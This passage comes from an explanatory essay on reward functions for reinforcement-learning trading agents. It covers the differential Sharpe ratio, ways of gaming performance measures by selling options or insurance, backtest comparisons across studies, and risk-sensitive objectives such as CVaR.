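| 20% | 0.15 | 28.5 |
| 25% | −6.1 | 35.6 |

The downside version rewards every extra gain, but an agent that has not yet lost money has a downside deviation of zero, so the formula divides by zero. After a few small losses, the rewards are enormous. The formula can also still reward a large loss when the agent has a losing record. For example, if A is −0.001, a loss of 10% gets a reward of +0.36.

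Some hedge funds use the Sterling ratio, which is the average portfolio return divided by the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low. Saffell considered this ratio but found drawdowns awkward to minimise, and cited earlier work in which the downside deviation ratio tracked it well.

### What the agent needs to observe

The same portfolio return can earn very different rewards at different times. At a daily standard deviation of 1%, a loss of 2% earns a reward of −2.27. After a calmer period, with the standard deviation at 0.5% and the same average, it earns −5.86. If the agent cannot see A and B, the same holdings, prices and action will sometimes bring a penalty more than twice as large, and the agent cannot tell why. Adding A and B to the state makes the reward Markov again, and this state augmentation takes only two extra numbers.

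Designers don't always give the agent A and B. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2023) train an agent on the differential Sharpe ratio with η at about 1/252. The agent sees its current holdings, 60 days of log returns for each asset and three measures of market volatility, but neither A nor B. It cannot work them out, because they depend on about a year of its own returns and it sees only the last 60 days of market returns.

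Moody and Saffell's learning method is less exposed to this problem. After each step, it adjusts the policy directly and treats A and B as constants, so it never has to predict future rewards. It still gives the agent its previous position because the cost of a trade depends on what the agent already holds.

The adaptation rate sets how quickly old results lose weight in the averages. At 1/252, a result from a year ago counts 37% as much as today's. At 0.1, the averages mostly reflect the last ten days or so, so after two good weeks the agent's next result is judged against a higher average. A rate this high may not suit a long-term investor. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* finds that human managers paid by their Sharpe ratio over a short period do significantly worse for investors with a longer horizon, even when the two horizons are not far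 apart.

The starting values matter more when the averages have a long memory. Sood and colleagues start A and B at zero, which makes the first reward zero divided by zero, so a program needs some rule for getting started. The next few rewards are inflated. If the first two days both bring gains of 1%, the second day's reward is about 8, compared with 0.91 for the same gain once the averages have settled. Running the averages for a while before training begins would avoid both problems.

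### Why the total only approximates the final ratio

If ηD exactly equaled the change in the running ratio at each step, the rewards would add up to the final running ratio minus the initial one. *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (Nawathe, Panguluri et al., 2024) describes the total reward as an attempt to approximate the Sharpe ratio for the whole period.

The approximation is good only for small moves. With η at 1/252, a gain of 25% raises the fund's running ratio from 0.100 to 0.107, but the reward for it is −6.05. The true ratio also peaks at a return of B/A, but it declines much more slowly than the reward beyond that point. Smaller errors on ordinary days can also accumulate over a long run.

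Even without these errors, the total reward would follow a ratio that gives recent returns more weight, whereas an investor reviewing ten years would normally count every year equally. A discount factor distorts the total further, because the intermediate values of the ratio no longer cancel when the changes are added up.

The reward also measures improvement in the Sharpe ratio rather than its level. Once A and B have adjusted, an agent whose results keep the same average and spread receives about zero reward per step, whether its Sharpe ratio is 0.1 or 1. A designer who watches the average reward during training could easily mistake a good, steady policy for one that has learned nothing.

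The general conversion from utilities to rewards provides an exact alternative. The reward at each step is the actual change in the agent's Sharpe ratio to date, and the state records the number of steps, the sum of the portfolio returns and the sum of their squares. Once there are enough returns for the ratio to exist, the rewards add up exactly to its total change from then on. The agent would maximise the expected Sharpe ratio of a single run, which is not quite the same as maximising the ratio for the strategy as a whole.

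### Raising the ratio without investing better

A manager with no skill at picking investments can still improve a Sharpe ratio by changing the pattern of gains and losses. Goetzmann and colleagues work out the best way to do this with options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a set price, so a manager who sells calls gives up large gains in exchange for a fee. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a set price, so a manager who sells puts collects a fee for covering the buyer's large losses.

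In their example, a manager holds a stock index with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, while the risk-free rate is 5%. The index alone has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. For each unit of the index, the manager then sells 0.77 calls that pay out if the index rises more than 12%, and 2.58 puts that pay out if it falls more than 12%. This raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748 that any set of options on the index could achieve. All the options trade at the standard theoretical price, so the improvement doesn't come from mispriced options. The portfolio's gains are now limited, and in a crash it loses several times as much as the index.

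In that example the true ratio goes up, but a short record can also show a higher ratio when the true one has fallen. Suppose a fund gains 3% or loses 1% each month with equal probability, so its monthly return has an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 2%, for a ratio of 0.5. It then starts selling insurance that brings in a premium of 0.5% a month and costs it 60% in one month out of 100. The insurance loses money on average, since the expected payout of 0.6% a month is more than the premium.

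| | Average per month | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance sold | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| Insurance sold, before any payout | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.75 |
| Insurance sold, true long-run figures | 0.9% | 6.3% | 0.14 |

The chance of five years without a payout is 55%, so most five-year records would show an improvement. The downside deviation ratio would improve too. An agent trained on a record without a payout would learn to sell as much insurance as it could. If the record included a payout, the differential Sharpe ratio for that month would be several hundred below zero, compared with about +1 or −1 in other months, and the agent might well learn to stop selling it.

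Goetzmann and colleagues describe a hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that boasted in 1998 of having the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Part of its success seems to have come from selling puts on American stock indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, show that under certain conditions there is a measure that managers cannot game, and that it resembles the average of a power utility function over the record. The utility −1/W from the discussion of the Kelly rule is one such function. Applied to each month's growth in wealth, it averages −0.990 for the fund without insurance and −1.000 for the fund that sells it, so it correctly ranks the fund that sells insurance lower. But if the record doesn't include a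 payout, that fund averages −0.986 and looks better.

Rácz's *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* describes a related statistic, the doubt ratio, which helps detect manipulation by estimating the risk aversion that a record implies. For a designer, a further advantage of an average utility over any of the ratios is that it is already a sum over steps, so the agent can receive each month's utility as a Markov reward without A, B or an approximation.

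### Combining several measures

Another response is to reward several measures at once, in the hope that an agent cannot exploit them all. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that a single measure invites reward hacking, and propose a weighted sum of four:

reward = w₁ × annualised return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio

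The last two terms use beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. The differential return is the average amount by which the portfolio beats a benchmark, divided by beta. The Treynor ratio is the annualised return above the risk-free rate, also divided by beta.

The designer now has to choose the weights, and equal weights favor return over risk because the formula uses an annual portfolio return but a daily downside deviation. If these are 10% and 0.7%, halving the downside deviation adds only as much to the reward as raising the annual return from 10% to 10.35%, even before counting the higher return's effect on the Treynor ratio. Srivastava and colleagues suggest rescaling the terms to comparable sizes, which helps, but choosing the scales still amounts to choosing weights.

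An agent may also be able to exploit one term at the expense of the rest. Suppose the risk-free rate is zero and the benchmark gains 10%. A portfolio that gains 10% with a beta of 1 has a Treynor ratio of 0.10, while one that gains 3% with a beta of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.30. With equal weights, the total reward is about 0.05 for the first portfolio and about 0.08 for the second. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays above some minimum, typically 0.3, but their agent can also bet against stocks, so it could push beta lower.

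They choose the weights by grid search, training an agent for each combination and comparing the results on historical data. Four weights that add up to 1, in steps of 0.1, give 286 combinations. The designer still needs a criterion for choosing the best of the 286 agents. That criterion is her real objective, and the composite reward is a means of training for it, much like the second reward function Sorg proposed. If she picks the agent with the highest Sharpe ratio, she is again using a measure that selling insurance can inflate.

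## Trading experiments in which only the reward was changed

A direct way to test which reward produces the better trader is to train the same agent on each reward and compare the results on prices it hasn't seen. Moody and Saffell published an early comparison of this kind in 2001. According to Sood and colleagues, it found that the differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent portfolio returns than a reward for profit, and Michael Dempster and Vasco Leemans found the same in 2006. Sood and colleagues used the differential Sharpe ratio for their own agent without trying another reward, so their results don't show how much the choice mattered. More recent comparisons differ on which reward is best.

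### Shares in the S&P 500

Filos trained each agent twice on the shares in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The reward was log returns in one run and the differential Sharpe ratio in the other, both net of trading costs. Two of the agents forecast prices and plan from the forecasts, while the others learn values or a policy directly. Filos designed one of the agents, the Mixture of Score Machines (MSM), himself.

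| Agent | Gain: log-return reward | Gain: differential Sharpe reward | Sharpe ratio: log-return reward | Sharpe ratio: differential Sharpe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear forecaster | 119.3% | 110.7% | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Neural-network forecaster | 146.2% | 142.3% | 0.91 | 1.49 |
| Value learner | 221.5% | 237.1% | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| Policy-gradient learner | 241.3% | 307.5% | 1.32 | 2.24 |
| MSM | 251.9% | 310.8% | 1.21 | 2.53 |

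The index gained 202.4%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.95. The two forecasting agents earned slightly more with log returns than with the differential Sharpe reward, but their Sharpe ratios were much lower. The other three did better on both measures with the differential Sharpe reward. Filos also pre-trained MSM by having it imitate a standard portfolio optimiser and train on simulated prices. That raised its gain to 381.7% with the differential Sharpe reward and 291.0% with log returns.

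When the reward was log returns, the agents that learned directly gained more than the index but had lower Sharpe ratios. This fits Filos's expectation that this reward produces volatile agents. He did not report turnover or drawdown for these pairs, so it is unclear what the agents did differently.

### Monthly trading in large American shares

Liu and Yang found almost the opposite. Each month, their agent chose weights for the 200 largest American stocks, buying some and betting against others. They retrained it every year on the previous ten years of data and tested it on the following year, from 2000 to 2020. They used PPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which estimates the value of each action and adjusts the policy towards those with higher estimates.

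| Reward | PPO: portfolio return | PPO: Sharpe ratio | DDPG: portfolio return | DDPG: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log return | 24.58% | 0.94 | 6.25% | 0.42 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6.29% | 0.41 | −0.89% | 0.03 |
| Differential downside deviation ratio | 22.62% | 0.85 | 8.23% | 0.62 |

With PPO, log returns produced the best agent on every measure, but with DDPG the downside reward did better. Liu and Yang nevertheless conclude that log returns are best on every measure. They argue that the agent's inputs behave like the returns on groups of stocks, so a neural network can relate them more easily to a reward that is also a return, and they note in support that the agent with the log-return reward learned fastest. This doesn't explain the DDPG results, because the inputs were the same for both algorithms.

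The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of reward. Switching from PPO to DDPG while keeping log returns as the reward lowered the portfolio return by 18 percentage points, and so did switching from log returns to the differential Sharpe ratio while keeping PPO.

The small amount of data may also have put the differential Sharpe ratio at a disadvantage. Ten years of monthly trading provide only 120 portfolio returns, and the reward's running averages need some of those to stabilize.

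### Turnover and drawdown in cryptocurrency futures

A more recent experiment recorded how the agents' behaviour differed. In *AllocFlow*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to trade cryptocurrency futures, contracts that let it bet on prices rising or falling. The agent chose new positions every hour in the 20 most heavily traded contracts. They first trained it to imitate an existing strategy, then continued its training with each of four rewards. The test ran from November 2024 to December 2025, with a fee of 0.05% on every trade. A daily turnover of 1 means the agent's trades in a day added up to the value of the account.

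| Reward | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio | Daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.8% | 29.1% | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| Sharpe ratio | 51.4% | 12.8% | 2.19 | 1.98 |
| Cumulative return | 60.6% | 16.8% | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| Mean return | 58.4% | 17.2% | 2.05 | 1.61 |
| "Risk-adjusted return" | −10.6% | 28.6% | −0.48 | 2.07 |

The agent trained on the "risk-adjusted return" reward lost money, had the lowest Sharpe ratio of all and had almost as large a drawdown as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward can adjust for risk in name without being useful for training. The other three rewards had roughly the effects you would expect from their names. The agent trained on cumulative return earned the most, and the one trained on the Sharpe ratio had the smallest drawdown and, by a narrow margin, the highest Sharpe ratio. It also traded more than the agents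 trained on returns, so its lower risk did not come from trading less.

The extra trading makes its result more sensitive to fees. At a turnover of 1.98, fees cost about 36% of the account a year, compared with 30% for the agent trained on cumulative return. If the fee doubled and both agents traded the same way, its annual return would fall to about 15% and the cumulative-return agent's to about 30%.

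The Sharpe reward used in training ignored fees, so an obvious remedy is to subtract them from the reward. When Wang and colleagues did this, daily turnover fell to 1.30, but the maximum drawdown rose to 26.0%. The annual return implied by their figures stayed at about 51%, so the agent lost about as much in trading gains as it saved in fees.

One reason may be that the agent's state did not include its current holdings, which determine how much it must trade to reach a new position and therefore the fee. A version with holdings in its state had a turnover of 1.38 and a higher ratio of annual return to maximum drawdown than the original. Here too, adding information to the state may help more than changing the reward.

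Changing the reward can also make little difference. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) describes an agent that decides when to close a bet that the S&P 500 will stay near its current level, made by selling a call and a put with the same strike price. The full reward included a penalty for very bad outcomes and a term for the extra income that option sellers tend to earn. The experiment removed each in turn and also tried a simpler, direct reward, training the agent from five random starting points each time.

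Average gains ranged from 34.3% to 36.8% across the rewards, a spread smaller than the standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points among runs with the full reward. Removing the penalty raised the average maximum drawdown from 4.00% to 4.16%. The agent started from a policy learned from labelled examples, which may have reduced the effect of changing the reward.

### Training one agent on several rewards

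A designer can train one agent on many combinations of rewards instead of choosing a single reward before training. In *Multi-Objective reward generalization*, Cornalba, Scassola and colleagues (2022) gave an agent four rewards: the latest log return, an average of recent log returns, a recent Sharpe ratio, and a profit given only when the agent closes a position. In each episode, they drew random weights for the four rewards and showed them to the agent along with recent prices. After training, the user can set the weights and get the corresponding behaviour without retraining.

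Cornalba and colleagues compared this agent with agents that were each trained on a single reward, using three cryptocurrencies, Apple shares and two stock indices. The multi-reward agent generally did about as well as the single-reward agents did on their own rewards, and its results varied less.

The combined agent had a clear advantage when the reward was the profit from closed positions. An agent trained only on that reward gets no feedback while it holds a position, and its training performance levelled off early. The combined agent could learn from the log return at every step and use what it learned on the harder reward. The gap was widest when the agents could only buy, and it narrowed when they could also bet on falling prices, which gave them more positions to close. On Bitcoin, the combined agent also spent less time holding the asset, so it was exposed to less risk.

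These tests assumed that trading was free. With a fee of 0.03%, both kinds of agent did poorly. Cornalba and colleagues blame the simple learning algorithm, not the rewards, but their comparison still provides little evidence about markets with trading fees.

### Why an agent can do badly on its own measure

MSM achieved less growth when Filos rewarded it for growth than when he used the differential Sharpe ratio. PPO had its lowest Sharpe ratio when Liu and Yang trained it on the differential Sharpe ratio. If training always found the best policy and the future resembled the past, a log-return reward could not produce less growth than another reward. Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay's survey of 167 publications, *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024), lists reasons why neither condition holds, including noisy prices, changing markets, delayed effects and short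 price histories.

The noise in daily returns is large compared with the differences an agent has to detect. Suppose one strategy beats another by 0.02% a day on average, or about 5% a year, and the daily difference in their returns has a standard deviation of 0.5%. It takes 2,500 trading days, or about ten years, for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Before then, the agent can easily learn to prefer the worse strategy.

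Limiting extreme rewards can improve a trading agent's performance. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) reports that a PPO agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.07 with capped rewards and 0.83 without the cap. Capping made the reward a less accurate measure of the investor's gains, but the agent learned more from it.

Delayed effects make it hard to tell which action earned a reward. If an agent buys a stock on Monday, adds to the position on Wednesday and sells on Friday, the final profit does not show which purchase was a good idea. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in training by holding each proposed portfolio fixed for 24 hours and scoring it on that period alone. They also compare eight proposals on the same prices, which removes much of the noise.

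Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, show that learning can fail even when the reward is right and data are plentiful. They use a simulated market for which other researchers had already derived the best policy. The agent is a broker that fills clients' orders and decides how fast to trade in the open market to offset them. Its rewards add up, on average, to the broker's true payoff.

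When some of the clients' orders were random, PPO averaged a payoff of −5.75 after four million steps, while the best policy earned about 0.13. The network was large enough, since one of the same size could closely copy the best policy when trained on the correct actions. The problem seems to lie partly in PPO's critic, the component that estimates future rewards. In 120 test situations, it identified the better of two nearby actions only 51.7% of the time, barely above chance.

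Wong and Campajola also multiplied every reward by 100. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the payoff fell in all five runs, to an average of −34.99. When two trading rewards produce different results, the difference may therefore reflect their scale as well as what they measure. For example, a typical daily log return is around 0.01, while a typical differential Sharpe reward is around 1.

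Overfitting is a separate problem. Each market has only one price history, so an agent can learn patterns that raise its reward on past prices but never recur. Liu and Yang trained their first agent on data from the 1990s, when technology shares rose strongly, and tested it on data from 2000, when those shares crashed. Cornalba and colleagues found that a model's performance on the data used to select it was only loosely related to its performance on later data.

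The training score can also differ from profit for simpler reasons. *AlphaPilot* (2026) trains a language-model agent to search for formulas that predict Chinese share prices. The version with the most accurate predictions did not earn the most, because profit also depends on how the system selects and weights stocks and on trading costs.

### How much the backtests can show

All the results from real markets come from backtests, which apply a strategy to past prices. The studies show that changing the reward can change the outcome as much as changing the algorithm. But they do not establish which reward is better, because they use different markets, trading frequencies and algorithms, and most of the comparisons are statistically weak.

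Researchers usually repeat training with several random seeds, numbers that determine the random choices in a run. Wang and colleagues used five seeds for the agent trained on the Sharpe ratio, and its Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation of 0.086 across the runs. The agent trained on cumulative return had a Sharpe ratio 0.042 lower, a difference smaller than that standard deviation. Liu and Yang also used five seeds, but they averaged the resulting portfolios and did not report how much results varied between seeds. Filos does not report the number of seeds.

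Running more seeds would not remove market luck, because every run faces the same prices. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over 14 months has a standard error of about 0.9 from market luck alone. Two agents that trade the same assets share some of this luck, so the error in the gap between their Sharpe ratios may be smaller, but it could still be much larger than 0.042.

The studies also calculate their figures differently. Filos multiplies the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of periods in the test, so a longer test gives a higher number. If his main test covered 2005 to 2018, as an earlier one did, MSM's ratios of 2.53 and 1.21 correspond to annual ratios of about 0.70 and 0.34. Liu and Yang define portfolio return as the total gain over the test. By that definition, their best agent earned 24.58% in 21 years, or about 1% a year, so they may have meant an annual figure.

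The gains and Sharpe ratios that Filos reports for the log-return reward are hard to reconcile. Let S be the Sharpe ratio on his scale and V the standard deviation of the portfolio return over the whole test. The simple returns add up to SV, and the total log return is about SV − V²/2, by the approximation used earlier. This can't exceed S²/2 for any V. For a Sharpe ratio of 1.21, the limit is 0.73, or a gain of 108%, but Filos reports 251.9%. All nine of his log-return results exceed the limit, and none of his differential Sharpe results does. He may have added up returns without compounding them, or calculated the ratios in some other way. Until that is clear, the large gap in Sharpe ratios between his two rewards is weak evidence.

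His thesis also prints the differential Sharpe formula with a plus sign instead of a minus, which would encourage gambling. The high Sharpe ratios suggest that the mistake is only in the text, but there is still some doubt about which reward the agents received.

Some of the reported drawdowns are impossible if they are percentages of a portfolio's value. In a smaller test with 12 stocks, Filos reports that the linear forecaster's portfolio fell by 179.6% in the 2008 crash and recovered after 2,596 days. A portfolio that lost more than 100% would have no money left to recover with. He may have measured the fall in percentage points of the initial investment. For example, a drop in the total gain from 250% to 70% is 180 points but only 51% of the portfolio's value.

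Backtests also tend to leave out the effect of the agent's own trades on prices, and Filos explicitly assumes there is none. The capped-reward agent in *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* finished its simulation with more than $1 trillion. A real fund of that size would push prices up when it bought and down when it sold.

Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, point out that researchers have no standard way to evaluate trading strategies and define trading costs differently or omit them. They also warn that researchers tend to publish good results and that private firms are unlikely to publish their latest work because so much money is at stake. Published experiments may therefore leave out both rewards that failed in testing and rewards that worked very well.

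## Variance, tail risk and other objectives that are not sums of rewards

Suppose one policy always earns a return of 5, while another earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the gamble, which averages 5.5, but many designers would prefer the certain 5. Skalse and Abate use this example to introduce risk-sensitive objectives, which depend on the spread of returns or the worst returns as well as the mean. These objectives let the designer choose how risk-averse the agent is, whereas a log-return reward fixes the degree of risk aversion.

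### Three risk-sensitive objectives

The simplest one subtracts a penalty for variance. If G is the return of a run and E stands for the average over runs,

score = E[G] − λ Var(G)

The designer sets the penalty λ (lambda). Exponential utility instead applies a curve to the return of each run before averaging. Converted back to the scale of the return, it is

score = −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aG)]

A larger *a* means more caution. For small *a*, the score is close to the mean minus *a*/2 times the variance, but a bad outcome lowers the score by more than an equally large good outcome raises it.

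Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a level of 10% is the average return over the worst 10% of runs. At a level of 100%, it is the ordinary mean, and as the level approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible return.

| Objective | Always 5 | 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 5.5 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| CVaR at 10% | 5 | 0 |

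An older measure, value at risk, is the return at the edge of the worst share of outcomes. It can improve while CVaR gets worse, as happens with the fund that sold insurance. Without selling insurance, the fund loses 1% in its bad months, so at a level of 5% both measures are −1%. Selling insurance improves the value at risk to −0.5%, because the premium offsets part of the loss in bad months and payouts occur in only one month out of 100. But the CVaR falls to −12.1%, because it averages in the payouts. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, train agents on CVaR for this reason.

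Like the Sharpe ratio, a variance penalty counts unusually high returns as risk. With λ = 3, a certain return of 0 scores 0, while an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The agent would therefore choose the certain 0, even though the gamble could not return less and might return more. CVaR never penalizes an improvement like this, because replacing some outcomes with better ones cannot lower the average of the worst outcomes.

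### A choice that depends on earlier luck

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al.) describes a task in which a variance penalty requires memory. The agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two random outcomes are equally likely and lead to the same state.

If the agent always picks 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it picks the opposite of what chance gave, its total is always 1, with no variance. Scoring each policy by its mean minus λ times its variance gives 1.5 − 0.25λ for the first and 1 for the second, so picking the opposite is better when λ is above 2.

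A memoryless agent can't pick the opposite of the reward it received, because it is in the same state whichever reward that was. Picking at random only adds variance. With λ at 3, its best policy is to pick 1 every time, which scores 0.75. For any Markov reward on these states, at least one memoryless policy is optimal, so no such reward can rank the opposite-picking policy above every memoryless one.

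Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, and fix it by state augmentation. If the state records the first reward, the designer can reward the agent for picking the opposite. But a variance penalty also violates independence, which state augmentation does not fix. With λ at 3, a certain 2 is better than a certain 1. If each is mixed equally with a certain 1, the preference reverses, because the first becomes an even chance of 2 or 1, which scores only 0.75, while the second is still a certain 1, which scores 1. So although a reward can pick out the best policy in this task, none can reproduce the variance penalty's whole ranking.

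The best policy for CVaR generally depends on history too. An agent that has already earned a lot can reasonably take a gamble that would be unwise after a poor start. Exponential utility is an exception when there is no discounting, because the reward earned so far multiplies the utility of every possible future by the same factor and so doesn't affect the choice between them. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result that, in undiscounted tasks of limited length, linear and exponential utilities are the only ones that dynamic programming can optimise without keeping track of the reward earned so far.

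### Why changing the reward numbers is not enough

Economists often model caution with a concave utility function, such as a square root or a logarithm, which rises more slowly as the total grows. It changes the ranking of gambles but not of guaranteed outcomes. A designer might hope to get the same effect by adjusting the reward for each step.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same way, the return under one must be a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. This affine change only alters the units and zero point of the return, so switching between the two rewards cannot change the agent's attitude to risk.

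Suppose, for example, that the discount factor is 0.5 and each step earns 0, 1 or 4. Earning 1 at every step forever gives a return of 2, and so does earning 0, then 4, then 0 forever. Replacing each reward with its square root turns the 4 into a 2 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The first trajectory still returns 2, but the second now returns only 1, so the first is preferred. If the rewards of 0 and 1 stay fixed, the two trajectories tie only when the third reward is 4.

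The proof uses ties like this one. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, an agent can reach any return between the two extremes by switching between two kinds of step in the right order. Every other step's reward is therefore part of some tie, and the ties determine all the rewards once the designer has chosen the scale. Below 0.5 there are gaps between the reachable returns, so this proof fails, but Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem still holds.

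The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment makes impossible. It has exceptions if only the possible sequences count. In an environment shaped like a tree, for example, only one path leads to each state, so each state determines the whole history and the designer can write a reward that transforms the return however she likes. But as with modal goals, that reward would work only in an environment whose structure she already knew.

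The theorem also assumes one fixed discount factor. The Markov Reward Theorem lets the discount depend on the step, which makes exponential utility possible when the original rewards are undiscounted and never negative. For example, under the utility 1 − 2^(−G), a step that originally earned 1 earns 0.5 and halves the value of everything after it. Two such steps are worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals 1 − 2⁻².

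In trading, wealth multiplies from one period to the next, so its logarithm is a sum of rewards. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because when Skalse and Abate list the logarithm among the utilities that a Markov reward cannot express, they mean the logarithm of a return that is itself a sum of rewards. If the agent instead bet a fixed dollar amount each time, its wealth would be such a sum. Winning a dollar would then raise log wealth by 0.69 for an agent with $1 and by 0.01 for an agent with $100, so the reward would depend on wealth and the state would have to include it.

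### Paying the agent for changes in the objective

When the objective is a function of all the rewards in a run, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way to turn it into a sum. At each step the agent receives the amount by which the objective has just changed:

new reward = f(r₀, …, r_t) − f(r₀, …, r_t₋₁)

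This again converts utilities to rewards. The practical task is to find a few statistics that are enough to calculate each change in utility, and to add them to the state.

Suppose a network engineer wants the slowest link on a route to be as fast as possible, so f is the minimum. The agent only needs to remember the lowest speed so far. If the links have speeds of 3, 5 and 1, the new rewards are 3, 0 (since 5 doesn't lower the minimum) and −2. They add up to 1, the speed of the slowest link. In the worst case the agent would have to store every past reward, but each objective that Nägele and colleagues studied needed only a few numbers.

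They also show why the agent must be able to see these numbers. In a two-step task, the agent first receives 1 or −1, then can take a gamble that pays 1 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the agent should gamble. After −1, it should choose the other action, because the gamble cannot raise the minimum reward above −1 but might lower it to −2.

In a simulated spacecraft landing, one agent received a penalty for its highest speed during the descent. A comparison agent received a penalty for its squared speed at every step, so its total penalty was an ordinary sum. The first agent consistently found a better trade-off between its highest speed and the rest of the task.

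Nägele and colleagues' trading experiment was less successful. They compared the differential Sharpe ratio with the exact change in the Sharpe ratio, using PPO and an earlier set-up by Sood and colleagues in which the agent divides its money among the 11 sectors of the S&P 500. They trained five agents on five years of prices, selected the one that did best on the following year's prices, and tested it on the year after that. They repeated this for ten periods between 2006 and 2021.

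| Average Sharpe ratio | Differential Sharpe reward | Exact Sharpe reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 | 13.33 |
| Selection year | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Test year | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The exact reward raised the training ratio by 27% but made no significant difference on new prices. The ratio's fall from above 10 in training to about 0.5 on new prices is a sign of severe overfitting. Nägele and colleagues expect the exact reward to perform better once improved market simulators solve this problem. For now, the error in the differential Sharpe ratio seems to matter much less than the shortage of data.

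### Choosing a target return

The method of Nägele and colleagues handles objectives that have a value for each run, which are then averaged. A single run has no CVaR, because CVaR compares runs with each other. There is a way round this, based on another formula for CVaR at level α:

CVaR = the highest value, over all y, of y − (1/α) E[max(y − G, 0)]

Here y is a target return, and the expected value is the average shortfall below it. Suppose the returns 1 to 10 are equally likely and the level is 20%. The worst two returns average 1.5. With a target of 2, one run in ten falls short by 1, so the formula gives 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. A target of 5 gives only 0, so it is not the right target.

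Once the designer fixes the target, the agent has the ordinary goal of minimizing its average shortfall. It needs to observe its total reward so far and receives a penalty for any shortfall at the end. The designer then searches over targets. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed this method in 2011.

The same approach works for a variance penalty, where a policy's score is the maximum of E[G − λ(G − y)²] over all targets y. In the task with two rewards, if λ = 3 and y = 1, a total of 1 scores 1 and a total of 2 scores −1. An agent maximizing this utility picks the opposite of what chance gave. For an agent that always picks 1, the score is highest at y = 1.5. Because the best target differs between policies, no single utility can reproduce the whole ranking.

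Ávila Pires and colleagues combine this record of past reward with distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of just the average. They call the record "stock" and update it after each reward:

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

A negative stock works like a debt. If the agent needs a return of 3, it starts with a stock of −3. A first reward of 1 reduces the shortfall to 2. With a discount factor of 0.5, later rewards count for half as much, so the agent needs 4 more units to make up the shortfall, and its stock becomes −4.

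For each action, the neural network estimates a set of possible future returns. The agent adds its stock to each return, applies the designer's utility function to the totals and picks the action with the highest average utility. For CVaR, the utility equals the total when it is negative and zero otherwise. If the utility instead penalises any distance from zero, the agent aims for an exact return. The user can change the target without retraining the agent by changing the initial stock. In a small grid, agents given target returns between −8 and 7 came within about 0.15 of the target on average.

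Abel and Ho say this work extends the theory of the Reward Hypothesis to goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Much of the work still fits ordinary reinforcement learning. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a reward can replace the objective if (1) the state includes the stock, (2) the objective is an expected utility and (3) multiplying all returns by the discount factor leaves the objective's ranking unchanged. Tasks without a time limit also need a utility that never rises or falls too steeply. The reward is again the change in utility, adjusted for discounting. Objectives that fail condition 2 or 3 have no such reward. One example is the rule that all policies with any chance of a negative return are equally unacceptable. Distributional methods can handle this rule in undiscounted tasks of limited length.

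### Changing only the attitude to risk

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested CVaR by training 30 agents, then running each one 200 times at each CVaR level, changing only the level. The agent starts in the corner of a four-by-four grid. A safe exit gives a reward of 1. A risky exit gives 3, but the agent must first cross a cell that gives −2 half the time. At low levels the agents went to the safe exit, and as the level rose, more of the runs ended at the risky one.

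The result also shows that CVaR can ignore large gains. The risky exit gives a total of about 3 or about 1, so on average it returns about twice as much as the safe exit. With the discount factor of 0.997, its bad outcome is worth 0.988, while the safe exit is worth 0.994. At levels up to 50%, CVaR counts only the bad outcome, so the agent gives up about 1 in average return to avoid a possible loss of 0.006. Few designers would want this, and a mixture of CVaR and the mean would avoid it.

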